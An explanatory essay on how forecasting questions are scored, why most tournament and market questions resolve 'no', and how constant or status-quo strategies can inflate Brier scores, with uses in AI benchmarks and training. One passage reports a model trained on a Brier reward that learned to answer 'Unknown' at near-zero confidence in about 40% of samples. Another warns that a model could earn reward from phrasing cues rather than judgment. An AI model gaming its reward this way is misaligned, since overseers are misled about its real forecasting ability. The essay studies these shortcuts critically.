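# Shortcut strategies that inflate forecasting scores without real judgment

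## How are forecasts scored, and what counts as a shortcut?

Judgmental forecasting means assigning probabilities to particular future events, such as a 30% chance that a bill becomes law by December. Once the date has passed, anyone can compare the probability with what happened, and comparisons across many questions produce a score. Contest organisers use these scores to find people whose estimates deserve trust. AI developers use them to test, and increasingly to train, language models, the kind of system behind chatbots.

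Ideally, a good score comes from judgment, meaning the ability to tell likely from unlikely events by weighing evidence about the particular case. It can also come from a shortcut, a rule that scores well because of how the question set was built and stops working on questions built differently. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed what is now the standard score partly because he feared that weather forecasters would start "playing the system". He wrote that it is often easier to analyse what a forecast does to one's score than to analyse the weather.

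### One question, taken apart

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the paper behind a benchmark of the same name, prints one real question in full. It comes from Metaculus, a website where thousands of people post forecasts. The question is whether the Cavendish banana will make up less than half of the world's banana exports before 2035. A paragraph of background describes how a fungus wiped out the previous export variety, the Gros Michel, and how a relative of that fungus is now spreading through Cavendish plantations, where every plant is a clone. The resolution criteria, the written rules for deciding the answer, are a single sentence: the answer is "yes" if the Cavendish share falls below 50% in any year from 2018 to 2034. Forecasting opened in November 2018 and closes on the last day of 2034.

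The resolver is the person, vote or program that applies the criteria. On Metaculus, only the site's administrators can resolve a question. They go by the criteria and treat the background as context, which may be wrong. So a forecaster who reads about the fungus and decides that the Cavendish is in trouble still has to judge whether the trouble will push the share under half, within one calendar year, by 2034. The criteria as printed include no source for the export figures, so the administrators will have to pick one. They can resolve a question as ambiguous if the facts remain unclear, or annul it if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. Nobody gets a score in either case.

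A forecast can depend heavily on those rules. In Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20*, a tournament question for 2026, 911 forecasters gave a combined forecast of 26%. A commenter on the blog Astral Codex Ten, going by the title alone, put the chance anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending on whether "AI-created" would include cases such as a human composition with an AI voice or a human recording of lyrics first drafted by an AI. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a new song with AI-generated vocals be streamed over 10 million* (2023) avoids some of this ambiguity because its criteria begin by defining the phrase in the title.

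### Tournaments, markets, tests and training

In a tournament, an organiser poses a batch of questions, ranks the entrants and often pays the best of them. One of the largest tournaments was the ACE programme of IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, which ran for four years on hundreds of geopolitical questions and had competitors update their forecasts daily. In a prediction market, people trade shares that pay out if an event happens. If a share that would pay a dollar sells for 26 cents, the traders are in effect giving the event a probability of about 26%. Metaculus instead collects probabilities directly and publishes their median, giving recent forecasts more weight. Market prices and combined forecasts like those on Metaculus are both crowd forecasts.

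For AI systems, the most trustworthy test is a live evaluation, in which nobody knows the answers when the forecasts are submitted. ForecastBench releases 1,000 questions every two weeks and gives AI teams 24 hours to submit forecasts. The questions then have to resolve, which for some takes ten years. Developers who want faster results run a backtest, in which the system forecasts questions that have already resolved, using only what people knew at some earlier date.

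Resolved questions can also be used to train a model by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question several times, each time reasoning in writing, often after searching for news, and ending with a probability. A program computes a reward from the gap between each probability and the outcome, and an algorithm then adjusts the model to make the steps in better-rewarded attempts more likely. In *FutureWorld* (2026), the reward is minus the squared gap, and an attempt that ends without a valid probability gets −1, the lowest possible reward. That system has to wait for real events to determine the outcomes. Rewards of this kind are sparse and slow to arrive, as the survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) notes, so archives of resolved questions are attractive. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a small model on about 50,000 questions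 from its own dataset plus 2,000 resolved Metaculus questions. These rewards depend on the final answer and its probability, not on the quality of the reasoning.

### Accuracy, the Brier score and the logarithmic score

Take a forecaster who gives four events 90%, 60%, 20% and 10%, and suppose that only the first one happens.

Her accuracy is the share of questions on which she leaned the right way, with 50% or more counting as "yes". She leaned wrong once, on the 60%, so she gets 75%. Accuracy is easy to explain but also easy to abuse. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) describes the classic case. In 1884 J. P. Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, published 2,803 forecasts of "tornado" or "no tornado", of which 96.6% were right. Two months later G. K. Gilbert replied that tornadoes had occurred on only 51 of those occasions. A person who wrote "no tornado" every time, without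 looking at a weather map, would have been right 98.2% of the time. Yet 28 of Finley's 100 "tornado" forecasts were right, far more than guessing would give, and his accuracy score didn't reflect that skill.

The Brier score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", averaged over questions. For the four forecasts the squares are 0.01, 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01, and the average is 0.105. Lower is better. Perfect foresight gets 0, and saying 50% to everything gets 0.25. (Brier's original version adds up the errors for rain and for no rain, so for two outcomes his numbers are double the modern ones.)

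Because the Brier score squares the error, a forecaster gets her lowest (best) expected score only by reporting the probability she believes. A score with this property is called strictly proper. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she says 70%, her expected Brier score is 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If she says 90%, it is 0.25, and if she says 100%, it is 0.30. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) shows that the plain distance between forecast and outcome lacks this property. For the same event, reporting 70% gives an expected distance of 0.42 and reporting 100% gives 0.30, so she can improve her expected score by exaggerating.

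It is also easy to make a proper score improper by accident. Kučinskas and colleagues propose a scale that is easier to read, one minus the square root of the average Brier score, and describe it as strictly proper too. A reader commented that on a single question this is just one minus the distance between the forecast and the outcome, which is not a proper score. The reader is right, although the problem fades as the number of questions grows.

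The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened. In the example, those probabilities are 90%, 40%, 80% and 90%, and their natural logarithms average −0.34. A perfect score is zero. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper, and it differs from the Brier score mostly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. A forecast of 99% for something that doesn't happen gets a Brier penalty of 0.98 and a logarithmic penalty of 4.6. At 99.9%, the Brier penalty is barely higher, while the logarithmic penalty is 6.9 and has no upper limit. Programmers therefore tend to set a minimum probability, and *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training forecasting agents, notes that the score is then no longer exactly proper.

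### What a Brier score is made of

A Brier score of 0.13, where lower is better, is hard to interpret without knowing the questions. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine a question set in which half the events have a 50% chance of happening and half have a 5% chance. A forecaster who predicts the 5% events perfectly but answers 50% on the rest scores about 0.125. One who knows only the base rate for the 5% events but lowers the Brier score on the rest from 0.25 to 0.15 scores about 0.10 and looks like the better forecaster.

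In 1973 Allan Murphy, who later wrote the history of the Finley case, published a way to separate the forecaster's contribution from that of the questions. In the vocabulary of Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, it runs:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

To compute the parts, sort the forecasts into bins, for example all those between 10% and 20%.

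- Miscalibration is the squared gap between the average forecast in a bin and the share of its events that happened, averaged over all forecasts. It is zero when events given 20% happen 20% of the time.
- Discrimination is the squared gap between that same share and the base rate, which is the share of all questions that turned out "yes". It is large when the forecaster gives high probabilities to events that happen and low ones to events that don't.
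- Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It belongs to the question set, and the forecaster can do nothing about it.

In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026), AI agents wrote 1,499 questions. Of those that resolved, 29.2% came out "yes", so the uncertainty is 0.292 × 0.708, or 0.207. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a miscalibration of 0.013 and a discrimination of 0.085. Adding the first to the uncertainty and subtracting the second gives its Brier score of 0.134, allowing for rounding. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash scored worse, at 0.179, mostly because its discrimination was only 0.054. GPT-5 Mini was slightly better calibrated than the larger GPT-5 but still scored worse, because it discriminated less well.

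Discrimination is harder to achieve than calibration. If a forecaster's 80% events happen 60% of the time, a statistician can relabel every 80% as 60% afterwards. But as Zhu and Ebert explain in their notes on verifying weather forecasts, this kind of relabelling can't separate cases that the forecaster gave the same probability.

An example from Paleka and colleagues shows how little calibration can mean by itself. A hundred cardinals enter a conclave, and there are a hundred questions, one for each man, on whether he will become pope. One forecaster gives everybody 1%. Exactly one of the hundred is elected, so her calibration is perfect, and she has said nothing about who it will be. A colleague gives 10% to each of five front-runners and 0.5% to each of the rest, and one of the five wins. His 10% events happened 20% of the time, so he is the worse calibrated of the two. Working out the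 other measures gives this:

| | 1% for everyone | 10% for five, 0.5% for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Miscalibration (lower is better) | 0 | 0.0005 |
| Discrimination (higher is better) | 0 | 0.0019 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.0099 | 0.0085 |
| Logarithmic score (closer to 0 is better) | −0.056 | −0.032 |

Both forecasters leaned "no" on every cardinal, so their accuracy is the same. The Brier score ranks the better-informed forecaster higher, but both scores are far better than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast on every question would get, and nearly all of that improvement comes from how easy the questions are.

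The usual remedy is a skill score, which is one minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by that of a reference forecast, a simple forecast that anybody could have made. Zero means no better than the reference, and 100% means perfect. Brier's paper has ten rain forecasts that score 0.19 on his doubled scale. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.42, so the skill is 1 − 0.19/0.42, or 55%. The choice of reference matters a good deal. Gemini 3 Pro's skill is about 35% against the base rate and about 46% against a constant 50%.

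### A test for shortcuts

Murphy's split suits daily rain forecasts, where "yes" always means rain. Merkle and Hartman point out that in a tournament, the outcomes differ from question to question. Whoever writes the question chooses whether to ask if a bill will pass or if it will fail, and so helps set the base rate.

Suppose we negated a random half of the 1,499 questions above. A forecaster who had weighed the evidence and said 20% would now say 80% on a negated question, and her squared error would be the same. But if a forecaster answered 29% to every question because about 29% of such questions turn out "yes", her average squared error would rise from 0.207 to roughly 0.293, which is worse than the 0.25 she would get by always answering 50%.

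One way to test a strategy is to ask whether it would keep its advantage over a simple reference forecast if other people had written the questions, chosen them by another method or resolved them under different rules. The test uses this advantage instead of the raw score because the raw score would change anyway, as the uncertainty term changes. A strategy that loses its advantage is a shortcut, but most real strategies will lose only part of it.

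The test applies to how a forecaster reaches a number, which the number alone may not reveal. Bosse and colleagues noticed that when a large institution has announced a plan and the question is whether it will happen within three months, the answer is almost always "no". One forecaster might learn to say "no" to such questions, while another might know how long the European Union usually takes to publish a regulation. They would give similar probabilities on these questions and earn similar scores. If the deadline were three years later, the first forecaster would still say "no", but the second would change her forecast.

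Luck can also raise a score without judgment, but it is not a shortcut. Each question has only one outcome, so a sensible 70% forecast will look wrong three times in ten. If each event in a set has a 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% beats one who says 60% by an average of only 0.01 in Brier score. It takes around 340 independent questions for that gap to reach twice its standard error. With enough new questions from the same source, luck averages out, but a shortcut keeps working because the new questions have the same regularities.

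Leaked answers are a third way to score well without judgment, mainly in backtests. Paleka and colleagues restricted a web search to January to September 2024 and looked up Nihon Hidankyo, the Japanese group that won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. The search returned a page dated January that mentioned the prize, which the committee announced in October. A system with that search tool can read the answer instead of forecasting it. A live evaluation prevents this because the answer doesn't exist yet, but it doesn't stop a forecaster from exploiting the fact that the organiser's questions usually resolve "no".

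Calling forecasting an "ungameable" measure of intelligence, as Bosse and colleagues do, therefore seems too strong. They are right that a forecasting test has an advantage over an exam whose answers are already online, but the advantage is only protection against leaks. Paleka and colleagues argue instead that published AI results are hard to trust because the systems could have exploited shortcuts, possibly without anyone intending it. They also concede that they have no proof that fixing the flaws would lower the results, so researchers need to measure, case by case, how much of a score comes from shortcuts.

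The stakes are modest in a human contest, where a prize might go to the wrong person. They are higher when the score is the training signal, because training then changes the model in whatever direction improves the score. *AlphaBet* proves that when the reward is a strictly proper score, the best possible policy is also the best possible forecaster. Such a reward favors honest probabilities, but the proof concerns an average over the training questions, and those questions have their own patterns. If questions with a certain turn of phrase resolve "yes" 80% of the time because of how a program generated them, then 80% is the honest probability for such a question, and a model that has learned only to recognize the phrase will earn a good reward by answering 80%.

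The same applies to supervising AI systems. A person who can't follow a system's reasoning about, say, a foreign central bank may instead use its forecasting record as a proxy for its judgment. If the system built that record on cues in how questions were phrased, the record won't help her when she writes her own question.

A reward can fail to encourage good forecasting even when the questions are sound. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* trained a model to name an answer and state its confidence, at first using only a Brier score as the reward. On hard questions, a correct guess at low confidence earned hardly more than a wrong one, and the model learned to answer "Unknown" with near-zero confidence in about 40% of samples. Adding a separate reward for correct answers reduced that share to about 4%.

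## Why do most tournament questions resolve "no", and what does betting on that earn?

Most questions on most forecasting sites resolve "no". On Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, 73.3% of all resolved markets ended in "no" and 26.7% in "yes", according to the company's own figures, cited in Protos' *This bot only bets 'No' on Polymarket*. On Metaculus, the historical share of "yes" is about 30%, according to a rough count by co-founder Anthony Aguirre that Dubrawski quotes on the Effective Altruism Forum. Bosse and colleagues used AI agents to write questions that weren't meant for a betting market, and 29.2% of those resolved "yes".

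On Kalshi, a federally licensed American market, how often questions resolve "yes" depends on the subject. Bartlett and O'Hara (2026), in *Adverse Selection in Prediction Markets*, separated "single-name" markets, which turn on one company or person, from "broad-based" ones on subjects such as inflation, stock indices or the price of Bitcoin. Single-name markets resolved "yes" 30.9% of the time, and broad-based ones 38.4%. These figures count every trade once, so heavily traded markets weigh more, and they aren't strictly comparable with Polymarket's.

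The share can also change quickly. Aguirre made his count because questions had stopped resolving mostly "no". From 1 March to 10 July, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, 54% of the yes/no questions that resolved on Metaculus resolved "yes", as did 62% of those in its pandemic section.

### Why "yes" is the rarer answer

A question usually resolves "yes" only if several things go right, so a single failure is enough for a "no". Suppose a bill has to get through a committee, two chambers and a president, and has a 75% chance at each stage if it survives the one before. It is likely to pass each stage, but its chance of becoming law is 0.75 to the fourth power, or about 32%.

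The choice of topics matters too. People ask about wars, bans, resignations and records because these would be news, and they would be news partly because they are uncommon. In the magazine Asterisk (2026), a former chief technology officer of Metaculus counted 2,821 markets on Polymarket and Kalshi that track risks, with titles like "US bank failure by January 31?". Of these, 199 concern armed conflicts and resolve every day or every week, so a single tense border can yield dozens of "no" answers in a year. (Questions that a program writes from news articles can lean the other way, since the articles mostly report things that happened.)

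Organisers also split one event into many questions. For the 2024 presidential election, Polymarket opened a separate yes/no market for each candidate, and only one could resolve "yes". Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, found 614,883 traded markets belonging to 255,427 events, or 2.4 per event. More than half of the events had one market, but political events averaged 4.1 and weather events 7.8. If exactly one market in each weather event resolved "yes", about 13% of weather markets would resolve "yes" regardless of the weather. Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026), in *Makers and Takers*, counted 3.7 "yes" contracts per event on Kalshi.

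Some of these groups can have more than one winner. Kalshi lists markets on which phrases the head of the US central bank will use at a press conference, and he may use several. But where only one answer can win, the organiser effectively sets the base rate by choosing how many answers to list. Splitting a temperature forecast into eight bands rather than four lowers the share of "yes" answers from 25% to 12.5% without adding any information about temperature.

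### What deadlines do to the share

Most things stay as they are from one week to the next, so a short deadline favors "no". Take an event that has a 3% chance of happening in any given month, for as long as it hasn't happened yet. The chance that a question about it resolves "yes" then depends heavily on how long the question stays open:

| Time until the deadline | Chance of "yes" |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 3% |
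| 6 months | 17% |
| 1 year | 31% |
| 3 years | 67% |
| 5 years | 84% |

A site that asks about the coming month should therefore have far fewer questions resolve "yes" than one that asks about the coming decade, even if both ask about the same sorts of events. This holds only for questions about whether something will happen by a given date. If the question is whether a stock index will close above some level on a particular day, choosing a later day makes the answer harder to predict but doesn't steadily raise the chance of "yes".

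Deadlines also distort the counts, because a question about whether something will happen by a certain date can resolve "yes" on any day but usually can't resolve "no" until the deadline. If 1,000 one-year questions about events with that 3% monthly chance all open on the same day, about 87 will have resolved after three months, all of them "yes". The "yes" share falls to 31% only at the end of the year. A base rate computed from a young or fast-growing platform is therefore likely to be too high. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe warn of a related problem in their own data, where purchases from the final month count only if the market resolved within weeks. The same effect may explain some of the 62% in Metaculus' pandemic section, where the questions were new, although the pandemic itself probably contributed more.

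### What a constant forecast earns

If 26.7% of questions resolve "yes", a person who answers 0% to every question is right 73.3% of the time. Her Brier score is 0.267, because she scores 1 on every "yes" question and 0 on the rest. That is worse than the 0.25 she would get by answering 50% to everything. If she answers 26.7% to everything, she scores about 0.196.

Writing b for the base rate and p for the constant forecast, the general rule is:

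Brier score = b(1 − b) + (p − b)²

The first term is the uncertainty of the question set from Murphy's split. The second is the penalty for missing the base rate, which is small for small misses. A person who guesses 35% instead of 26.7% scores 0.203, barely worse than the best constant. Any constant between about 3.4% and 50% beats answering 50%, so the strategy needs only a rough idea of how often "yes" comes up, which anyone can get from a page of old questions. But the strategy fails under the logarithmic score if the constant is 0%, because the penalty for a wrong 0% has no limit.

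An example with 100 questions, 27 of which resolve "yes", shows how much of a good forecaster's score this strategy can match. A skilled forecaster gives 40 of the questions a 55% chance of "yes", and 22 of them resolve that way. She gives the other 60 an 8.3% chance, and 5 resolve "yes". Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, and questions in the first group resolve "yes" more than six times as often as those in the second.

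| Strategy | Accuracy | Brier score (lower is better) | Gain over always saying 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 27% | 0.250 | 0 |
| Always 0% | 73% | 0.270 | −0.020 |
| Always 27% | 73% | 0.197 | 0.053 |
| Skilled forecaster | 77% | 0.145 | 0.105 |

Forecasting 27% on every question, without reading any of them, achieves half of her improvement over a constant 50% forecast, and its accuracy is only four percentage points below hers. If the reference forecast is 27% instead of 50%, the constant 27% forecast has a skill score of zero and hers is about 27%.

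A competent crowd does beat this baseline. *Metaculus’ predictions are much better than low-information priors* tests a slightly more refined constant, which uses only the questions that had already resolved in the same categories. The constant is the number of "yes" answers plus one, divided by the number of resolved questions plus two. A category with 30 "yes" out of 100 gives 31/102, or 30.4%, and a category with no history gives 50%. Metaculus' predictions did much better than this.

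A constant forecast also does badly when the share of questions resolving "yes" changes. Someone who always said 30%, based on Metaculus' history, would have scored about 0.306 on that spring and summer's questions, 54% of which resolved "yes". That is much worse than the 0.25 earned by always saying 50%. A forecaster who followed the case counts had a chance to notice that "yes" had become more likely.

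The base rate is still a good place to start. Forecasters should adjust it for anything else they know about a question, and use it unchanged if they know nothing more. It becomes a shortcut when they stop there and take their score as evidence that they understood the cases.

### What Finley's critics proposed

Sergeant Finley's tornado forecasts of 1884 are an extreme case of the same thing. Tornadoes occurred in only 1.8% of the cases he forecast, and he would have been more accurate if he had always predicted "no tornado". His 100 tornado warnings caught 28 tornadoes, but another 23 occurred in the 2,703 cases where he had forecast none. The other 2,680 forecasts were correct, and most were easy.

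According to Murphy, G. K. Gilbert objected that Finley had treated forecasting a tornado and forecasting no tornado as equally difficult. Gilbert threw out the 2,680 easy successes, when Finley forecast no tornado and none occurred. That left 123 occasions on which Finley warned of a tornado, one occurred, or both. Both happened on 28 of them, which gives a score of 0.228. Gilbert also allowed for lucky hits. Scattering 100 warnings at random would hit a tornado about 1.8 times, and subtracting those hits from both 28 and 123 lowers the score to 0.216.

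The philosopher C. S. Peirce replied in *Science* that November with a different measure. Finley had warned of a tornado on 55% of the occasions when one came and 2.6% of those when none did. Peirce subtracted the second share from the first and got 0.523. Both his formula and Gilbert's give zero to a forecaster who never issues a warning. Peirce's measure is still used under other names, and CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts* reports Finley's score on it as 52%, next to a 36% improvement over chance on another common measure.

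The mathematician M. H. Doolittle used yet another method and got 0.142. His figure matches a modern skill score. Tornadoes followed 28% of Finley's "tornado" forecasts and 0.85% of his "no tornado" forecasts. If Finley had stated those probabilities instead, his Brier score would have been 0.0153, compared with 0.0179 for a constant forecast of 1.8%, which gives a skill score of 14.2%.

How much skill Finley had therefore depends on the measure. Peirce's gives heavy weight to catching the rare event and penalizes false alarms lightly, which may well be appropriate for tornadoes. But all three critics agreed that always forecasting "no" deserves no credit.

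### The bot that only bets "no"

In April 2026 Sterling Crispin, an artist and former Apple researcher, released the code for Nothing Ever Happens, a program that buys only "no" shares on Polymarket. He justified the strategy by saying that 73.4% of Polymarket's markets resolve "no". He also told people not to expect a profit and labelled the code as entertainment. According to Protos, he has been losing money.

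The base rate Crispin quoted was about right, but a bettor has to buy "no" shares at the market price. Suppose the bot picks markets at random and pays 75 cents for a share that returns a dollar if the answer is "no". It gains 25 cents 73.3% of the time and loses 75 cents 26.7% of the time, for an average loss of 1.7 cents per share. At 73.3 cents, it breaks even before costs. A constant forecast can look good in a scored tournament next to someone who says 50%, but the bot has to trade at prices set by people who can also read Polymarket's statistics.

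After the announcement spread, Crispin pointed out that the bot has to buy "no" below 73 cents. He had set a ceiling of 65 cents and had the bot look for new markets with prices nearer 50. Those markets are not a random sample of the site, because "no" is cheap where traders see an unusually good reason to expect "yes". In a random sample, paying 65 cents would earn 8.3 cents a share. But if the traders' prices are accurate, "no" wins 65% of the time in the markets where it costs 65 cents, and the bot earns nothing. The plan works only if "no" is too cheap at the prices the bot pays, which can't be determined from the site-wide rate of 73.3%.

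Polymarket has also sold bets under the same name. Each bundles several unlikely events, such as a Chinese invasion of Taiwan and an American acquisition of Greenland, and pays out on "nothing" if none of them happens. Traders gave "nothing" a 56% chance in the edition for 2026. Several unlikely events can together produce odds that low. If five independent events each have an 11% chance, the chance that none happens is 56%. In two earlier editions, one about Jerome Powell and one about American military strikes, at least one of the listed events happened.

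### Is "yes" too expensive?

Bettors on horse races have long overpaid for longshots and underpaid for favorites, a pattern economists call the favorite-longshot bias. On a prediction market, a longshot can be a "yes" share on an unlikely event or a "no" share on a near-certain one. Because most "yes" shares are cheap, this bias is easily confused with a general fondness for "yes".

Bürgi and colleagues found a longshot bias in Kalshi prices from 2021 to April 2025. Buyers of shares costing less than 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money, while shares above 50 cents made small gains. Small pricing errors can cause such losses. A 5-cent share that wins 3% of the time is only two cents too expensive, but it loses 40% on average. When they regressed the profit on "yes" shares against the price, the fitted line showed that "yes" was about 1.6 cents too expensive at 5 cents, about right at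 50 cents, and 1.5 cents too cheap at 95 cents. In that sample, then, "yes" shares were overpriced when they were longshots, not across the board.

A larger set of Kalshi trades does show a preference for "yes" that is separate from the preference for longshots. *The microstructure of wealth transfer in prediction markets*, by the analyst who posts as jonbecker, compared the two sides at the same price across 72.1 million trades. Buying "yes" at 1 cent lost 41% on average, whereas buying "no" at 1 cent gained 23%. If traders had only been overpaying for longshots, both bets should have lost money.

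Bartlett and O'Hara found much of the excess in single-name markets, where "yes" cost 4.5 percentage points more than the outcomes justified, compared with 0.2 points in broad-based markets. The gap in single-name markets was widest in the middle of the price range, where events that traders priced in the forties happened 37% of the time. In one such market, buyers paid an average of 29 cents for "yes" on whether the actor Mark Wahlberg would attend the 2026 Super Bowl, which he did not.

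People seem to be similarly overoptimistic about personal goals. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) examines play-money markets that Manifold users opened on whether they would meet their own goals. Prices were also about 4.5 points too high. Around 8% of these markets never resolved to "yes" or "no" because the creator cancelled them, resolved them to a probability or left them open. If all of those had been failures, the gap would be 7.9 points, and if all had been successes, there would be no gap. The second assumption seems less likely for goals that people quietly dropped.

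The evidence from Polymarket is harder to read. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe looked at every purchase below 10 cents, of either side, and got opposite answers depending on how they averaged:

- When every market counts equally, the purchases lost 6.3%.
- When every event counts equally, however many markets it contains, they gained 4.1%.
- When every dollar counts equally, they lost 19.3%, but the margin of error runs from a loss of 47% to a gain of 8%.

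The first two results differ because cheap shares tended to have worse returns in events with many markets, although returns didn't fall steadily as the number of markets rose. So splitting an event into many questions may lower the returns on cheap shares as well as multiply the "no" answers. Politics and cryptocurrency markets showed the classic bias under both of the study's main methods, but sports markets did not.

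In *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, Qiu and Qiu (2026) found that longshots were overpriced mainly when the day in question was still far off. In the last twelve hours, favorites were overpriced instead, by a margin nearly ten times as wide. A person buying "no" in these markets would have profited mostly from other people's overconfidence about the most likely temperature, rather than from a tendency for nothing to happen. Simple corrections to the prices brought no statistically significant improvement.

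When "yes" is overpriced, traders should be able to profit by selling it, and on Kalshi some do. Traders there can either post an offer and wait or accept someone else's. Bartlett and O'Hara calculated that those who post offers in single-name markets would have earned $9.91 million before fees if they had sold "yes" and never bought it, against $4.58 million for trading both ways. But the profits from only selling varied more than three times as much from market to market, and the return relative to risk was a third lower. A seller of "yes" loses when the event happens, and loses most when the buyers knew it would. Bürgi and colleagues add that the markets are too small to interest most professional investors. They calculate that people who posted offers for shares at 50 cents or more earned 2.6% on average, with a standard deviation of 33%.

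Military questions are the worst place to bet "no" by default. ACDC's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) defines a longshot as a bet at 35 cents or less, and finds that 14% of longshots on Polymarket won, compared with 52% on military and defence markets. Longshots should not win that often unless the prices are badly wrong or the buyers know something the market doesn't. In the last twelve hours before these markets closed, more longshot money went on the winning side than on the losing side. Someone who bets against an air strike because strikes are rare may be betting against someone who knows that one has been ordered.

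## When is predicting no change a shortcut, and when is it sound judgment?

A status quo forecast is a prediction that the current situation will last until the deadline. Organisers mostly ask whether something new will happen, so the status quo forecast is usually "no" and is easy to confuse with the habit of answering "no" to everything. But if the question is whether X will still be president on 31 December, the status quo forecast is "yes", and someone who answers "no" out of habit is predicting that X will leave office by then.

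ForecastBench has questions of both kinds, because a program writes half of them by filling public data into templates. The computer scientist Kevin Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs*, calculated how often each sort of templated question had resolved "yes". Some of his figures:

| Question | Share "yes" | Status quo answer |
|---|---|---|
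| Will a vaccine for this disease exist by the date? | 0% | no |
| Will this swimmer still hold the world record? | 99% | yes |
| Will this chess player's rating be at least 1% higher? | 1% | no |
| Will this chess player rank as high as now, or higher? | 68% | yes |
| Will this share price be higher than today? | 58% | none |

A person who always says "no" does well on the vaccine questions and terribly on the swimmer questions, while a person who always predicts no change does well on both. Rewording the questions so that "yes" becomes "no" would change the first person's score but not the second's.

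Predicting no change doesn't help with the share price, which will almost certainly move one way or the other. Always answering 58% isn't a safe substitute either. In the two sets of questions from autumn 2025 that Murphy used for testing, only about 33% of the share-price questions resolved "yes". At that rate, a constant 58% would score about 0.28, worse than saying 50% every time.

It also isn't always obvious what "no change" means, because a temperature can change while its seasonal pattern stays the same. Some ForecastBench questions ask whether a French weather station will be warmer on a later date than it is now. At Mont-de-Marsan, the average on 26 October 2025 was 11.7°C. The answer for January is probably "no", even without any change in the climate. Murphy's model for these questions collects about 270 readings from around the same calendar date in earlier years and counts how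 many were warmer than the current reading. It scored 59.1 on the Brier Index, a scale Kučinskas and colleagues proposed, on which always saying 50% scores 50. Cassi, an AI system near the top of ForecastBench's leaderboard, scored 51.0 on the same questions.

Predicting no change in interest rates also requires deciding what to hold fixed, which can take judgment. The yield on six-month US Treasury bills fell from about 5.25% to about 3.5% between 2024 and 2026, so for much of that time "no change" could have meant the same yield or the same rate of decline. Murphy judged that about 8 of his 36 economic series had strong trends and that 18 were effectively random walks, where the latest movement doesn't help predict the next one.

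### The constant-hazard model

The simplest way to get a probability out of "things usually stay as they are" is to assume a constant monthly chance of change, as in the earlier example of deadlines. Statisticians call that chance the hazard. Suppose a researcher looks at 600 months of rule by comparable leaders and counts 12 departures. The hazard is 2% a month. The chance that a leader survives six months is 0.98 to the sixth power, or 88.6%, which leaves an 11.4% chance of a departure. In general:

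chance of change = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

where h is the monthly hazard and n is the number of months left.

As long as nothing happens, the forecast falls as the deadline approaches. It is 9.6% with five months left, then 7.8%, 5.9%, 4.0%, and 2.0% in the final month. The forecaster can make these updates knowing only how much time is left, although they might look like the result of following the news and growing more confident.

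These forecasts can be perfectly calibrated. If the model is right and she makes 1,000 six-month forecasts, about 114 of the leaders will leave office. Her expected Brier score is 0.101, far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. But like the forecaster who gave every cardinal 1%, she doesn't know which leaders will leave or when.

She can even show discrimination without that knowledge if the deadlines differ. Suppose half of the questions run for one month and half for three years. Her forecasts are 2% and 51.7%, and the longer questions resolve in favor of change far more often. Her Brier score is about 0.135, while a constant forecast at the overall base rate would score 0.196, so she earns a skill score of 31% by using only the deadlines to tell the questions apart. She does know how the chance of change grows with time, and that knowledge would carry over to questions by another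 author, but it gives her no insight into any particular government.

The model's assumption often fails. Presidents tend to leave when their terms end, so a forecast for a deadline just after inauguration day should be very different from one for a deadline just before it. The hazard also differs between leaders. If half of them have a monthly hazard of 1% and half have 10%, the average starts at 5.5%, but after a year most of the high-risk leaders have left office and the average among those remaining is about 3.2%. A forecaster who corrects for these things is already weighing evidence about the particular case, and there is no sharp line between that arithmetic and judgment.

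### Why starting from the status quo is good advice

In *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Gardner (2015) recommend starting with the base rate for similar cases and only then adjusting for the details, as superforecasters, the people with the best records in IARPA's ACE tournament, tended to do. One reason is that the Brier score penalizes any move away from the true probability. If the chance of a departure is 11.4% and a forecaster says 25% because of an alarming article that contains no real information, she adds about 0.02 to an expected score of 0.101. A few such adjustments per question can easily worsen her score by more than the occasional good one improves it.

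Experts seem to make many such adjustments. In the study behind *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock had 284 experts forecast political and economic developments over roughly two decades. Many questions offered three outcomes, such as no change, more of something or less of it. He compared the experts with crude rules, including rules that assumed each country's recent trend would continue, and found no area in which the experts clearly did better. The experts had plenty of information beyond the past figures that the rules used, but on balance it didn't help them.

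This is good evidence for taking simple rules seriously, but it doesn't show that they predict change well. A rule can score better than competing forecasts because those forecasts keep predicting changes that don't happen.

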